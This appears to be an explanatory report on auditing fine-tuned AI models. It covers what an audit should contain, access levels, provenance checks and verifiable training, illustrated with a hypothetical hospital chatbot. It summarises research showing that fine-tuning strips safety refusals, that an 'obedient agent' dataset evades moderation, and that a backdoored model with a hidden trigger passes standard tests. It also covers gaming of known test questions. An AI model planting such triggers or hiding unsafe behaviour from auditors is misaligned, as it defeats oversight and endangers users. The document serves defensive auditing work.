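# Auditing a fine-tuned AI model: what the audit should contain and how its evidence could be standardised for regulators

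## Why a fine-tuned model needs an audit of its own

Fine-tuning means training an existing AI model further. A company takes a language model that can already hold a conversation and trains it a little more on examples of the answers it wants, so that the model suits a particular job. This is far cheaper than training a model from scratch, and it is now very common. Hugging Face (2026), which runs a leading public site for sharing models, counted more than two million public models there, including over 113,000 derived from one family, Alibaba's Qwen.

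Every fine-tuned model has its own set of weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine how it turns an input into an output. Safety tests of the original model cover only the original weights. Once somebody changes or adds to those weights, the old results may no longer hold, and the only way to find out is to examine the new model. In 2023 researchers showed that fine-tuning can invalidate the earlier results even when the new training data are harmless.

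### What fine-tuning does to the weights

The base model is the model as it stood before the fine-tuning in question, whether or not its developer had already trained it to follow instructions. In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies examples of the behaviour wanted. Each one usually has a system prompt s (standing instructions from whoever operates the model), a user's message u and the reply a that the model should give. If θ stands for the base model's weights and Δθ for the change, training looks for the Δθ that makes this sum over all m examples as small as possible:

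Σ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

Here p is the probability that the changed model gives the wanted reply. The sum has no term for anything outside the m examples. If the base model refuses to explain how to make a poison, and no example touches on poisons, training does nothing to protect that refusal. It may weaken as a side effect of changes made for other reasons.

Reinforcement learning trains a model with a score instead of examples of the wanted replies. The model produces replies, a reward function grades them, and training adjusts the weights to favour replies that score well. *Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) explains that developers often estimate the reward from people's ratings of the model's outputs. The reward can also come from a customer. McKay reported on the website Maginative that OpenAI sold a version in which the customer provided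 the grader.

Either kind of training can change all the weights, or it can leave them alone and train a small set of added weights, known as an adapter. The commonest adapter is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*. A language model consists largely of weight matrices. Take one of them, W₀, with d rows and k columns. LoRA freezes W₀ and trains two thin matrices, B (d rows, r columns) and A (r rows, k columns), where the rank r is a small number. The layer then behaves as if its weights were

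W = W₀ + BA

In practice, a constant scales BA. B starts at zero, so the model is identical to its base when training starts.

*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs and an adapter of rank 8 as typical examples. At those sizes, the full matrix has 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 weights, and the adapter has 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, or 1/256 as many. For GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the size of a saved fine-tuned version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes by adapting only some of the matrices at rank 4.

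A few thousand trained numbers can shift every weight in a layer, because the product BA has as many entries as W₀. An auditor therefore cannot judge the size of the change from the size of the adapter file. The trainer can also add BA to W₀ and store only the sum, rather than keep the adapter as a separate file, and the result looks like any other complete model. An auditor then needs the exact base model to recover the change, by subtracting its weights from those of the fine-tuned model.

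### Who fine-tunes, and what they know about the base model

The original developer knows the most about a model because it has the base weights, the earlier saved versions (checkpoints), the training data and the results of its own tests. The developer also did the fine-tuning that produced much of what the public thinks of as the finished model.

A customer of a fine-tuning service knows the least about the model. The customer uploads a dataset, the vendor trains the model on its own machines, and the customer gets back an address for sending questions to the model. The customer never sees the weights, before or after training. In 2023, OpenAI let customers control only one training setting for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number of passes over the data. OpenAI is now closing this service. According to its *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never used the service lost access in May 2026,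 and the remaining customers can start no new training after 6 January 2027. Their existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the base models, so for a while customers will be using models they can no longer retrain, even to check how a problem arose.

Anyone who downloads open weights can inspect all of the base model's weights and run any test on it, but they know only what the developer chose to publish about its training data and earlier safety tests. They may not even know the model's full ancestry. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, a study of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, traced large family trees that link fine-tuned models to their parents, so the "base" that somebody downloads may already have been fine-tuned by someone they don't know.

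These gaps limit what an audit can conclude. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the leading AI companies, argues that an audit of a company building on someone else's model is fully credible only if that model has been audited too. The proposal concentrates on developers who keep their weights secret, so it leaves most of the fine-tuned models on Hugging Face without the required audit of the underlying model.

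### What counts as an audit

*Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2018), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for obtaining objective evidence and judging how far it meets stated criteria. This general definition predates the debate about AI. An organisation may audit itself (a first-party audit), a customer may audit its supplier (second-party), or an independent body or public authority may carry out the audit (third-party). The 2026 edition keeps this division. Mökander and colleagues add that the auditor must communicate the result to the people it concerns.

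An evaluation is narrower than an audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model or of the organisation that runs it. For example, sending a model 300 dangerous requests and counting the refusals is an evaluation. It becomes part of an audit when someone independent compares the count with a criterion, checks that the model tested is the model in use, and reports a conclusion. In *Auditing AI Behavior*, Diakopoulos (2026) distinguishes the two by independence and prefers "evaluation" when the team that built the product does the testing.

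Certification goes further than an audit. ISO's *Conformity assessment* page defines it as an independent body's written assurance that a product meets specified requirements. An audit can instead end in a list of failures. ISO writes standards but does not issue certificates.

The word "standard" has two uses here. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) separates AI standards, which set out what a system or its vendor must do, from AI audit standards, which set out how to conduct the audit. For a medical chatbot, an AI standard might require the model to refuse to give lethal doses, while an audit standard might set how many test questions the auditor must ask and who scores the answers. Two auditors can apply the same AI standard to the same model and still get results that can't be compared, because they tested it in different ways.

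Fine-tuning can also go unexamined when audits are divided into stages. Mökander and colleagues propose three layers of audit, covering the company that provides a model, the model before its release, and the applications built on it. Fine-tuning by a third party happens after the model audit and before the application exists. If the application's auditor assumes that the model audit's findings still hold, nobody checks how fine-tuning changed the model.

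How deeply an auditor can examine a model depends on their access to it. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats this as the minimum for an informative audit, since it yields evidence about the actual system. With white-box access, the auditor can also read the model's weights and its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that this lets auditors mount stronger attacks, study the mechanisms behind bad behaviour, and fine-tune the model further to bring out dormant abilities. They class training data and documentation separately, as "outside-the-box" access, whereas *Frontier AI Auditing* counts training data as part of white-box access. An agreement that promises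 an auditor "white-box access" should therefore list what that access includes.

### The first demonstration that safety can weaken

In October 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues published *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They studied Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, which has open weights, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they could access only through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Both models had already undergone extensive safety training. The researchers compiled 330 harmful instructions from the two companies' lists of prohibited uses, 30 in each of 11 categories. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the harmfulness rate was the share of answers that scored 5.

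In the experiments that matter most for ordinary users, they trained the models on popular public datasets meant to make a model more useful. Alpaca and Dolly contain everyday instructions with answers; LLaVA-Instruct is for models that handle images. One pass over the data gave these harmfulness rates:

| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
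| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

For Llama-2 fine-tuned on Alpaca, that is a rise from 1 of the 330 instructions to about 53. The system prompt was the same before and after training, so it cannot explain the difference. Qi and colleagues suggest two possible explanations but do not decide between them. The model may lose its earlier safety training as it learns something new, or training it to be more helpful may conflict with its tendency to refuse.

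Higher learning rates and smaller batches (fewer examples per training step) generally did more damage, so two models fine-tuned on the same data can differ in safety. Safety declined consistently more in some categories of harm, including malware and fraud, than in others, so a test that covers only a few categories could miss most of the loss. Mixing 500 examples of safe behaviour into the Alpaca data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 31.8% to 19.7%, still well above its rate before fine-tuning.

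Deliberate attacks did far more damage. Ten harmful examples, costing under 20 cents, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8%. Another ten examples contained nothing overtly harmful but trained the model to play an "absolutely obedient agent". They raised the rate from 0% to 87.3%, and none of the moderation tools the researchers tried flagged the data. The researchers also built a model with a hidden trigger. On the plain test instructions, its rate was 4.2%, close to that of the untouched model, so an auditor who reran only the standard test would have passed it. When three chosen words were added to each instruction, the rate was 63.3%.

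These numbers come from only two models, both from 2023. The Llama-2 figures above come from training all the weights, so they do not show how much effect training an adapter would have. Outsiders can hardly repeat the GPT-3.5 Turbo half of the work, since OpenAI scheduled that model and its fine-tuned versions for shutdown in October 2026. Later work found less uniform results, which is a reason to test each fine-tuned model rather than assume that its safety has been lost or preserved.

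### An example: the hospital chatbot

In a hypothetical case, a company that supplies software to hospitals wants a chatbot to answer patients' questions. It downloads an open model with 8 billion weights, whose developer has already trained it to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. The company then trains a LoRA adapter on 6,000 questions from patients, with answers that nurses wrote. The questions cover topics such as preparing for a scan, caring for a wound and dealing with a missed tablet, and none of the data is harmful. The hospital puts the chatbot on its website.

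The supplier has the base weights, the adapter and the 6,000 examples, and could show an auditor all of them. It does not have the base model's training data, and it knows only the safety results the developer published. The hospital has only black-box access, through a chat window. The developer does not know the adapter exists. When a patient asks whether to double a dose of blood thinner, or how many painkillers would be fatal, the base model and the adapter together produce the answer, but the developer tested only the base model.

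## Setting the audit's questions, pass marks and access

The hospital wants to know whether its chatbot is safe. An auditor cannot test that question as it stands, because no single result would settle it. The auditor has to replace it with narrower claims, each of which some possible result would prove wrong. Four questions cover what fine-tuning can do to a model:

1. Did the intended change happen? The supplier wanted answers like a nurse's, and the model may not have learned to give them.
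2. What did the model lose? It may refuse fewer dangerous requests than its base, or know less about subjects outside the training data.
3. What did it gain by accident? Thousands of confident answers about wound care may have taught it to sound confident about drugs that no example mentioned.
4. Could someone have planted a behaviour? A person who could edit the training data, or the base model before the supplier downloaded it, could have trained in a response to a secret trigger.

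For the second question, a testable claim might be: "When asked for a lethal dose of a common painkiller in 300 different wordings, the chatbot, running with the hospital's system prompt, gives the dose in fewer than 2% of its answers." Six such answers would refute it. The fourth question is harder because failing to find a trigger does not prove that there is none. The auditor can claim only that a stated search, with a known success rate on models with planted behaviours, found nothing.

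A model can also pass a test for the wrong reason. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses a framework by Salaudeen and colleagues that separates several ways this happens. Construct validity concerns whether the test measures the property in the claim. *DataShield* (2026) found that harmless fine-tuning made models more willing to comply with harmful requests, even though they could still recognise them. A quiz that asked such a model to label dangerous requests would miss this change. Content validity concerns whether the test covers the full scope of the claim. A test about painkillers alone cannot support a claim about all medicines. External validity concerns whether the result carries over to other settings, such as from single questions to a long conversation with a frightened patient.

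### Choosing the comparison model

The most direct comparison is between the fine-tuned model and its exact base checkpoint, which the auditor can identify by its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file. If both models run with the same system prompt, settings and scoring, any difference larger than chance would produce comes from the fine-tuning. The comparison does not show whether these training data caused the difference or any fine-tuning would have. It also misses faults that the two models share, including any planted in the base.

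To separate those causes, the auditor can fine-tune the same base on neutral data, with the same method and amount of training. If refusals weaken equally in both fine-tuned models, the nurses' answers are probably not the cause. One control may not be enough. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examined 150 checkpoints made from two base models and two datasets, and found that every setting studied affected measured safety, often substantially. Weaker refusals put patients at the same risk whatever the cause, so a matching loss in the control does not excuse them. The comparison also requires training the base again, which customers of OpenAI's fine-tuning service are losing the ability to do.

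The previous release is the right comparison for deciding whether to install an update. It shows whether users will be better or worse off, but not why, because the base model, the data and the system prompt may all have changed together. A company that relies on this comparison alone can also miss a gradual decline. If each release is allowed to be one point worse than the last, ten releases can add up to a ten-point drop.

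Whichever model the auditor chooses, the result depends on the test. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes a Llama model with 8 billion weights, fine-tuned on school mathematics problems, that was much less harmful than its base model on one benchmark, SORRY-Bench, but more harmful on another, BeaverTails-Intent. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out that even giving both models the same test does not guarantee a fair comparison. If the base model refuses with "I can't help with that" and the fine-tuned chatbot refuses with "Please ring the ward", a scorer that looks for stock refusal phrases would count the second answer as a failure to refuse.

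### Fixing the pass marks before testing

An auditor who sees the results before settling the method can nearly always find a reasonable-looking choice of test, scorer or exclusions that turns a fail into a pass. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, ran 60,112 scored evaluations of six models and listed 29 such choices in the analysis. Scoring refusals by keyword instead of with a judge model would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. Gringras had publicly registered the plan beforehand, including a two-percentage-point margin within which results would count as equivalent. When some of the registered questions turned out not to test a safety property, Gringras added a new benchmark in an addendum and kept the old questions as a control. Because the original plan was public, readers can see what was corrected.

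*Evaluation Cards* (2026) recommends registering the hypotheses, thresholds, decision rules and allowed deviations before a test runs. Some regulators already work this way. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lets makers of AI medical devices submit planned changes, and the method for validating them, for review in advance. A change that cannot meet the plan's acceptance criteria needs a new submission, as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) notes. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code, asks developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to describe and justify their criteria for acceptable risk in a framework that they confirm at least two weeks before release.

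No source gives a pass mark that suits every model. According to *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026), the evidence required depends on the claim, how severe and reversible an error would be, and the alternatives. It also warns against using a single average score that hides a serious weakness. Averages can also hide differences between models. Gringras found that one way of splitting a task among several model calls lowered measured safety by 7.3 points on average, but on one benchmark Claude Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points and Llama 4 gained 18.8. An audit should therefore set a separate pass mark for each serious kind of harm and apply it to the exact model and setup in use.

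Pass marks come in two forms. An absolute limit caps the fine-tuned model's own rate of harmful answers, for instance at under 2%. A relative limit caps the difference from a comparison model: no worse than the base by more than one point. With p for the share of harmful answers, the two limits are

p(fine-tuned) < 2%

p(fine-tuned) − p(base) ≤ 1 percentage point

A model whose rate of harmful answers rises from 0.2% to 1.6% passes the absolute limit but fails the relative one, because the rate is eight times higher. The reverse happens when the comparison model is poor. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, tested models against the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. GPT-5.5 violated the strictest rules in 31.7% of tests, against 41.5% for the older GPT-4o. It would pass any requirement to be no worse than its predecessor but fail any absolute limit below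 31.7%. An audit needs both limits because a model can pass a relative limit while sharing the comparison model's faults, and can pass an absolute limit after a large decline.

The auditor must also fix the judge model in advance. Rhodes and Singer had three judge models score GPT-4o's answers on the strict rules and got violation rates of 22.5%, 35.0% and 42.5%. With a limit of 30%, the model would have passed under one judge and failed under the other two. The judges ranked the models almost identically, which favours relative limits, but the researchers had too little data to show that the size of the gap between models is also stable across judges. A margin of one percentage point also requires a large test, because in 300 answers it amounts to a difference of three, which chance could easily produce.

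### Turning a written policy into test items

Organisations have often already written down how their models should behave. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) presents an automated way to test a model against such a document. It used 46 statements from OpenAI's policy, 49 from Anthropic's and 23 from Google's rules for a chatbot called Sparrow. For each statement, GPT-4.1 proposed scenarios and wrote prompts based on them. One scenario for "Be rationally optimistic" was a student who has failed an exam and wants encouragement. GPT-4.1 also answered the prompts and scored the answers from 1 to 5, and those scores guided the next round of writing. The researchers then picked 20 prompts per statement, spread evenly across the scores, and checked a small sample by hand. Sixteen models from six developers answered the resulting 2,360 prompts, and judge models marked whether each answer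 followed the statement.

The main measurement was deliberately lenient: each developer's model judged its own answers against that developer's policy. Anthropic scored 0.816, OpenAI 0.759 and Google 0.64, where 1 would mean that every answer complied. These scores don't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers chose prompts to draw out both good and bad answers. To estimate how often patients will get a bad answer, an auditor has to sample questions that patients really ask.

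Some failures came from the policy's wording. One OpenAI statement tells the model to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to give only generic advice with a disclaimer. The judges marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR, even though the explanation could have saved a life. An auditor should therefore read a sample of failures before counting them, ideally in a trial run, so that the policy can be corrected before the pass marks are set.

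Tests derived from a policy also cannot show that the policy is right. In *Following the Flow the Law Requires* (2026), a study of voice agents for debt collection, the training data and the tests both came from one specification. A separate review found 11 defects linked to the specification, three of which had not shown up in the corresponding test scores. The hospital's clinicians therefore have to review the rules as well as the chatbot's score against them.

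Many rules cannot be tested with prompts. Rhodes and Singer, of the company Confidential Core AI, extracted 1,003 rules from eleven documents, and a panel of three models judged by majority that a single response could comply with or violate 489 of them. The share was 68.0% for AI developers' own policies but 25.4% for financial conduct regulation, which mostly places duties on firms. An auditor has to check such duties through documents and interviews. For each testable rule, Rhodes and Singer wrote four prompts: a direct request, a realistic scenario, a borderline case and an attempt to pressure the model.

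A model can also pass by refusing every question. *Pluralistic Behavior Suite* (2025), which covers 300 organisations' policies in 30 industries, starts with permitted questions and changes each one slightly to make it prohibited. The hospital could pair "Can I take today's tablet an hour late?" with "Can I take two tablets to make up for the one I missed?" and require the model to respond correctly to both.

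### How much access each question needs

Casper and colleagues made the original case in 2024 that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. A language model accepts too many possible inputs to test them all, so the findings depend on what the auditor thinks to ask. A developer who knows the test questions can also adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Queries can therefore reveal failures but cannot rule them out. The paper's example is a model that might flatter users' political views. If nobody could recover a user's politics from the model's internal activations, that would be stronger evidence against such flattery than any number of sample conversations.

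The same paper lists the techniques that each level of access allows. Applied to the four questions, the levels compare as follows:

| Access | What the auditor can do | Use for the four questions |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Run test sets and try attacks by hand | Tests the intended change; measures losses and accidental gains the auditor thinks to test; finds a planted behaviour only by hitting its trigger |
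| Output probabilities | See how likely the model was to give each possible answer | Measures losses and gains more precisely, including a refusal that is close to failing |
| Weights and activations | Compute attacks from the weights, examine internals, fine-tune further | Gives leads on accidental or planted behaviour that nobody thought to test |
| Training data and staff | Read the examples and ask how the team made the model | Shows what change the team intended and where an unwanted behaviour may have come from |

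Later evidence for the argument is mixed. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) supports it, as tests on a model's internals often found substantial bias where input-output tests had shown little. *AuditBench* (2026) provides evidence against it. It gave an AI agent various tools for finding hidden behaviours in test models, and the most successful tools needed only black-box access. White-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models and made little difference on another. *Computation, not weight access* (2026) found query access sufficient for a routine audit, but it studied small clinical prediction networks, which are much simpler than language models. These results make white-box access worth requesting for the third and fourth questions, as an addition to thorough black-box testing.

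Access also includes information and time. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) define three levels that combine depth of access to a model with the amount of information supplied about it, from AL1 (black-box, minimal information) to AL3 (white-box, comprehensive information). They suggest that AL1 might suit a minor update to an existing model, but a developer could call almost any fine-tuning a minor update, including the ten-example attacks by Qi and colleagues. The EU's code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, whereas outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week. Charnock and colleagues say that three weeks or less usually leaves no time to design new tests or rerun failed ones.

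### Developers' objections and the proposed remedies

Developers fear that an auditor could leak their weights or trade secrets. Even sharing output probabilities carries some risk, because an outsider can use them to work out a model's size and parts of its design, as Charnock and colleagues note. Supervising auditors also takes staff time. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, objected to giving outside evaluators "non-restrictive" access and preferred methods such as bug bounties after release. Those methods may find faults, but only after the public has been exposed to them.

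Casper and colleagues propose technical, physical and legal remedies. A developer can run the auditor's white-box analyses on its own servers and return only the results, so the weights stay in place. Designing this kind of remote service is still a research problem, because some combinations of results would let an auditor reconstruct the weights. Auditors can also work in a secure room at the developer's site, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear facilities. This gives them more freedom than a remote service but requires travel. Confidentiality contracts and conflict-of-interest rules, long established in financial auditing, can support either arrangement. Charnock and colleagues suggest adding accounts that expire automatically and a single member of staff to coordinate the work, which would reduce the burden on the developer.

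Auditors need to keep their test questions secret from the developer, because the questions may otherwise end up in its training data and make later results worthless. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) tested a way to protect both the questions and the model's weights with a secure enclave, a processor that encrypts its memory and issues a signed record of the software it is running. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite answered questions that no model had processed before, without Google seeing the questions or the evaluators receiving the weights. The protection was incomplete because the evaluators could not inspect all of Google's code, and Google's own services signed and verified the software record. The pilot covered only questions and answers, so it did not test whether an enclave could support an examination of the model's internals.

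### The hospital's audit plan

Most of these objections don't apply to the hospital chatbot, because anyone can download its base model. The supplier's adapter is commercially valuable and the 6,000 questions may contain patients' details, so the auditor could examine both at the supplier's office. The pass marks below are illustrative; the hospital's clinicians would have to set and justify the real ones.

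| Question | Claim to test | Compare with | Pass mark | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the intended change happen? | Nurses accept its answers to new patient questions | Base model | At least 95% accepted, and more than for the base | Outputs |
| What did it lose? | It still refuses to give lethal doses | Base model and harmless fine-tunes | Under 2% harmful answers, and at most 1 point worse than the base | Outputs; base weights to train the controls |
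| What did it gain by accident? | It does not invent doses for drugs absent from its training data | Base model and harmless fine-tunes | Under 1% invented doses, and no more than the base | Outputs and training data; weights for further leads |
| Could someone have planted a behaviour? | A search with a known success rate finds no trigger | Base model and harmless fine-tunes | No unexplained finding | Weights, activations, training data and staff |

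This is the hospital's first chatbot, so the auditor has no previous release to compare it with. A behaviour planted in the base model's training data would appear in the base model, the chatbot and every harmless fine-tune, so the auditor would have to search the base model itself for it.

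## Checking the record of how the model was made

The hospital's audit plan compares the chatbot with its base model and with harmless fine-tunes of the same base. Those comparisons depend on the supplier's account of what it trained, on which data and from which starting point. If the supplier names the wrong base model, the auditor will measure the wrong difference. Before testing, the auditor collects the record of how the model was made and checks as much of it as possible against the files.

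### What the record should contain

An auditor needs six things from the developer:

1. Cryptographic hashes of the base checkpoint and the adapter. These identify the exact files, which a model's name does not. The tokenizer (the file that splits text into the units a model reads) and any compressed copy of the weights need hashes too, because a change to either can alter the answers.
2. The sources of the training data, and what the developer filtered out. These show what the team meant to teach and who had a chance to add examples.
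3. The training settings, including the learning rate, batch size, number of passes over the data, adapter rank and random seed. Qi and colleagues found that settings affect how much safety a model loses, and nobody can repeat the training without them.
4. An account of how the developer chose the released checkpoint. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* page, its service saves a checkpoint after each pass and keeps the last three. A developer who ran safety tests on one of them and released another has no safety results for the released model.
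5. The system prompt and filters used in deployment. If a filter blocks answers about overdoses, the model behind it may be giving such answers freely, and the hospital then depends entirely on the filter.
6. Known failures, such as complaints, failed tests and abandoned versions. They show the auditor where to test first. An empty list after months of use suggests that nobody kept one.

### Checking the files and the base model

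The quickest check is to recompute the file's hash, which takes minutes, and compare it with the recorded one. Changing a single weight produces a different hash. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), from an industry body that writes security guidance, call for this comparison at least once a year and whenever a model changes hands. A match proves only that the file is the one somebody recorded. If an attacker replaced the adapter before the supplier computed the hash, the hashes would still match.

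A digital signature adds evidence of who released the file. The developer signs the model with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The Cloud Security Alliance wants developers to sign every version before release, and someone to verify the signature each time the model changes hands or loads from storage. Its auditors also check who can use the private key, because someone who stole it could sign a different model. Neither a hash nor a signature is evidence of how the developer produced the weights.

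An auditor who has the weights can test the supplier's claim about the base model by subtracting the named base's weights from the fine-tuned model's. If the supplier named the true base and merged a LoRA adapter of rank 16 into it, the difference has rank at most 16 in each adapted layer and is zero everywhere else, apart from rounding. If the supplier named an unrelated base, the differences will be large and spread across the whole model.

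An auditor with only black-box access needs a statistical test of where the model came from. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) defines the task as deciding whether a suspect model was derived from a given base model, through further training or compression, or trained independently. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) divides the methods into watermarks and fingerprints. A watermark works only if the base model's developer added it in advance, while a fingerprint relies on traits the base model already has.

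The strongest published evidence comes from *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025). The paper's test checks for a link between the order in which the base model saw its training texts and how the suspect model responds to those texts. An independently trained model should show no such link. For 25 of 29 models fine-tuned from a family called Pythia, a link this strong had at most a 1 in 100 million probability of arising by chance. The four exceptions were all of the smallest size tested, 1.4 billion weights, and three of them had become much worse at predicting ordinary text. The test requires the base model's ordered training data, which few developers publish.

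Even a successful test may identify only the family of models that a model came from. *Stemma* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 14 source models in seven groups. Each group has a raw pretrained model, a version trained to follow instructions, and six variants made by fine-tuning, merging, compression and similar methods. The benchmark counts any match within a group as correct. A method could therefore score perfectly without showing whether the hospital's chatbot came from the instruction-following version, which its developer had trained to refuse dangerous requests, or from the raw one, which may never have had that training.

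### Repeating the training

The auditor can also retrain the model from the recipe and compare the result with the released model. This takes about as much computation as the original training, which is little for an adapter trained on 6,000 short examples. The new adapter will rarely have the same hash as the released one, because graphics processors can add numbers in varying orders and round them differently. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a stricter version in which several parties run the same computation, with that variation removed, and a referee settles any disagreement. This version works if at least one party is honest. Replaying only parts of the training between saved checkpoints takes less computation but gives only statistical assurance.

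If the auditor can't reproduce the model exactly, they can retrain it several times with different random seeds and check whether the released model falls within the normal spread. A large discrepancy would show that the record is incomplete or false. Agreement is weaker evidence that the record is accurate. If somebody added 50 examples with a secret trigger to the real training data and left them out of the record, the released and retrained models could still give similar answers to every question that lacks the trigger.

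Time is running out to retrain models made on commercial services. OpenAI will close its service to new training in January 2027, and on the 14th of that month it will shut down GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, along with all their fine-tuned versions. Its evaluation tool was due to shut down on 30 November 2026, so customers need copies of any results they want an auditor to see. Microsoft kept fine-tuning of GPT-4o open until at least the end of September 2026 and plans to retire deployed versions on 31 March 2027.

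### Cryptographic proofs and secure hardware

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that a computation took place as described, without revealing the weights or the data. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint of the private data that prevents later changes. Software then rewrites the computation as equations over whole numbers. A matrix multiplication becomes a set of long sums, which the auditor checks by sending random challenges. For a sum of 2ⁿ terms, n rounds are enough to catch a false answer with overwhelming probability. For functions that are hard to write as arithmetic, the developer proves that each input-output pair appears in a public table.

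Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, applied this to LoRA fine-tuning. Their proof covers the model's predictions on the training examples, the calculation of how the weights should change, and the update itself. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) ties such a proof to three of the items in the auditor's record: the hash of the base model, a description of the training settings and a commitment to the dataset. Xia and colleagues collected the reported costs in November 2026, listing zkLoRA under its newer name, VeriLoRA:

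| System | What the proof covers | Time to produce the proof | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriLoRA | One training step, models of 3 to 13 billion weights | 122–249 seconds, plus 156–554 seconds for the commitment | One 80 GB graphics processor |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | One training step, adapters of rank 8 or 16 | 16.8–31.2 seconds | Two to four 80 GB graphics processors |
| zkLLMPoT | A finished checkpoint's score on a 512-token text | 41–59 seconds at 1.1–1.5 billion weights; 131 seconds at 13 billion | One 40 GB graphics processor |

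The systems used different settings, so the times are not directly comparable. VeriLoRA's proof takes about a thousand times as long as the training step it covers. Training on the hospital's 6,000 examples three times in batches of eight takes 2,250 steps. If proving each step took as long as the table shows, proving the whole run would take 3 to 6.5 days with VeriLoRA, or 10 to 20 hours with Verifiable Fine-Tuning. That is manageable for a single release but burdensome for a supplier that retrains every week.

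A valid proof establishes that the developer trained on the committed data, but not that those data are free of poisoned examples. The systems that Xia and colleagues measured convert the model to whole-number or fixed-point arithmetic, so the auditor has to confirm that the hospital runs the version the proof covers.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of the computation by proving the model's test score instead of how it was trained. The auditor chooses how to score the model, and the developer then commits to the weights. The auditor reveals the test texts only after that, so the developer cannot tune the model to the test. The developer then proves the score that the committed weights achieve. The auditor can check the proof in under half a second, although the reported timings cover the main operations rather than a complete proof. The method also scores only how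 likely the model is to produce given texts, such as a written refusal, which is narrower than judging the answers it writes in conversation.

Secure hardware is the fast alternative. A secure enclave, like the one in Trask and colleagues' pilot with Google, could run the training and sign a record of the program it used. The auditor must then trust the chip's maker and the enclave's design, as Xia and colleagues point out.

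### Examining the training data

An auditor usually starts by tracing where the examples came from. The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to check that the developer has documented every source and every change to the data, restricted who can edit it, and kept versions so that each model can be matched to the dataset it was trained on. Auditors also check whether the developer screened for corrupted or suspicious examples before training. At the hospital, an auditor would find out which nurse wrote each answer and whether anyone could edit the file afterwards.

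Content filters can then search the examples for openly harmful material. They check one example at a time, so they miss the damage that Qi and colleagues found from training on ordinary instructions. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to measure how much each harmless-looking example contributes to that damage.

Their method treats a change in the weights as movement in a direction. They trained one copy of a model on 10,000 comparisons that favour safe answers and another on 3,000 harmful examples. Subtracting the original weights from each copy's weights gives a "safety direction" and a "danger direction". When they then fine-tuned the Qwen3-8B model on 5,000 harmless examples from Dolly, the weights moved steadily in the danger direction and hardly at all in the safety direction. The model's safety score fell from about 5 to below 1, but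 only from 5 to 4 during the early part of training, when the weights moved fastest. A supplier who tested an early checkpoint and then trained a little longer could have missed most of the drop.

The risk score for a single example takes three steps:

1. Calculate how one small training step on that example alone would change each weight matrix that has an adapter.
2. Scale each change to length one, then measure how closely it points in the danger direction and in the safety direction. Without the scaling, short answers get high scores whether or not they are risky.
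3. Subtract the safety figure from the danger figure for each matrix, and add up the results.

For an example z, this gives

risk(z) = Σₘ ( ⟨uₘ(z), dₘ⟩ − ⟨uₘ(z), sₘ⟩ )

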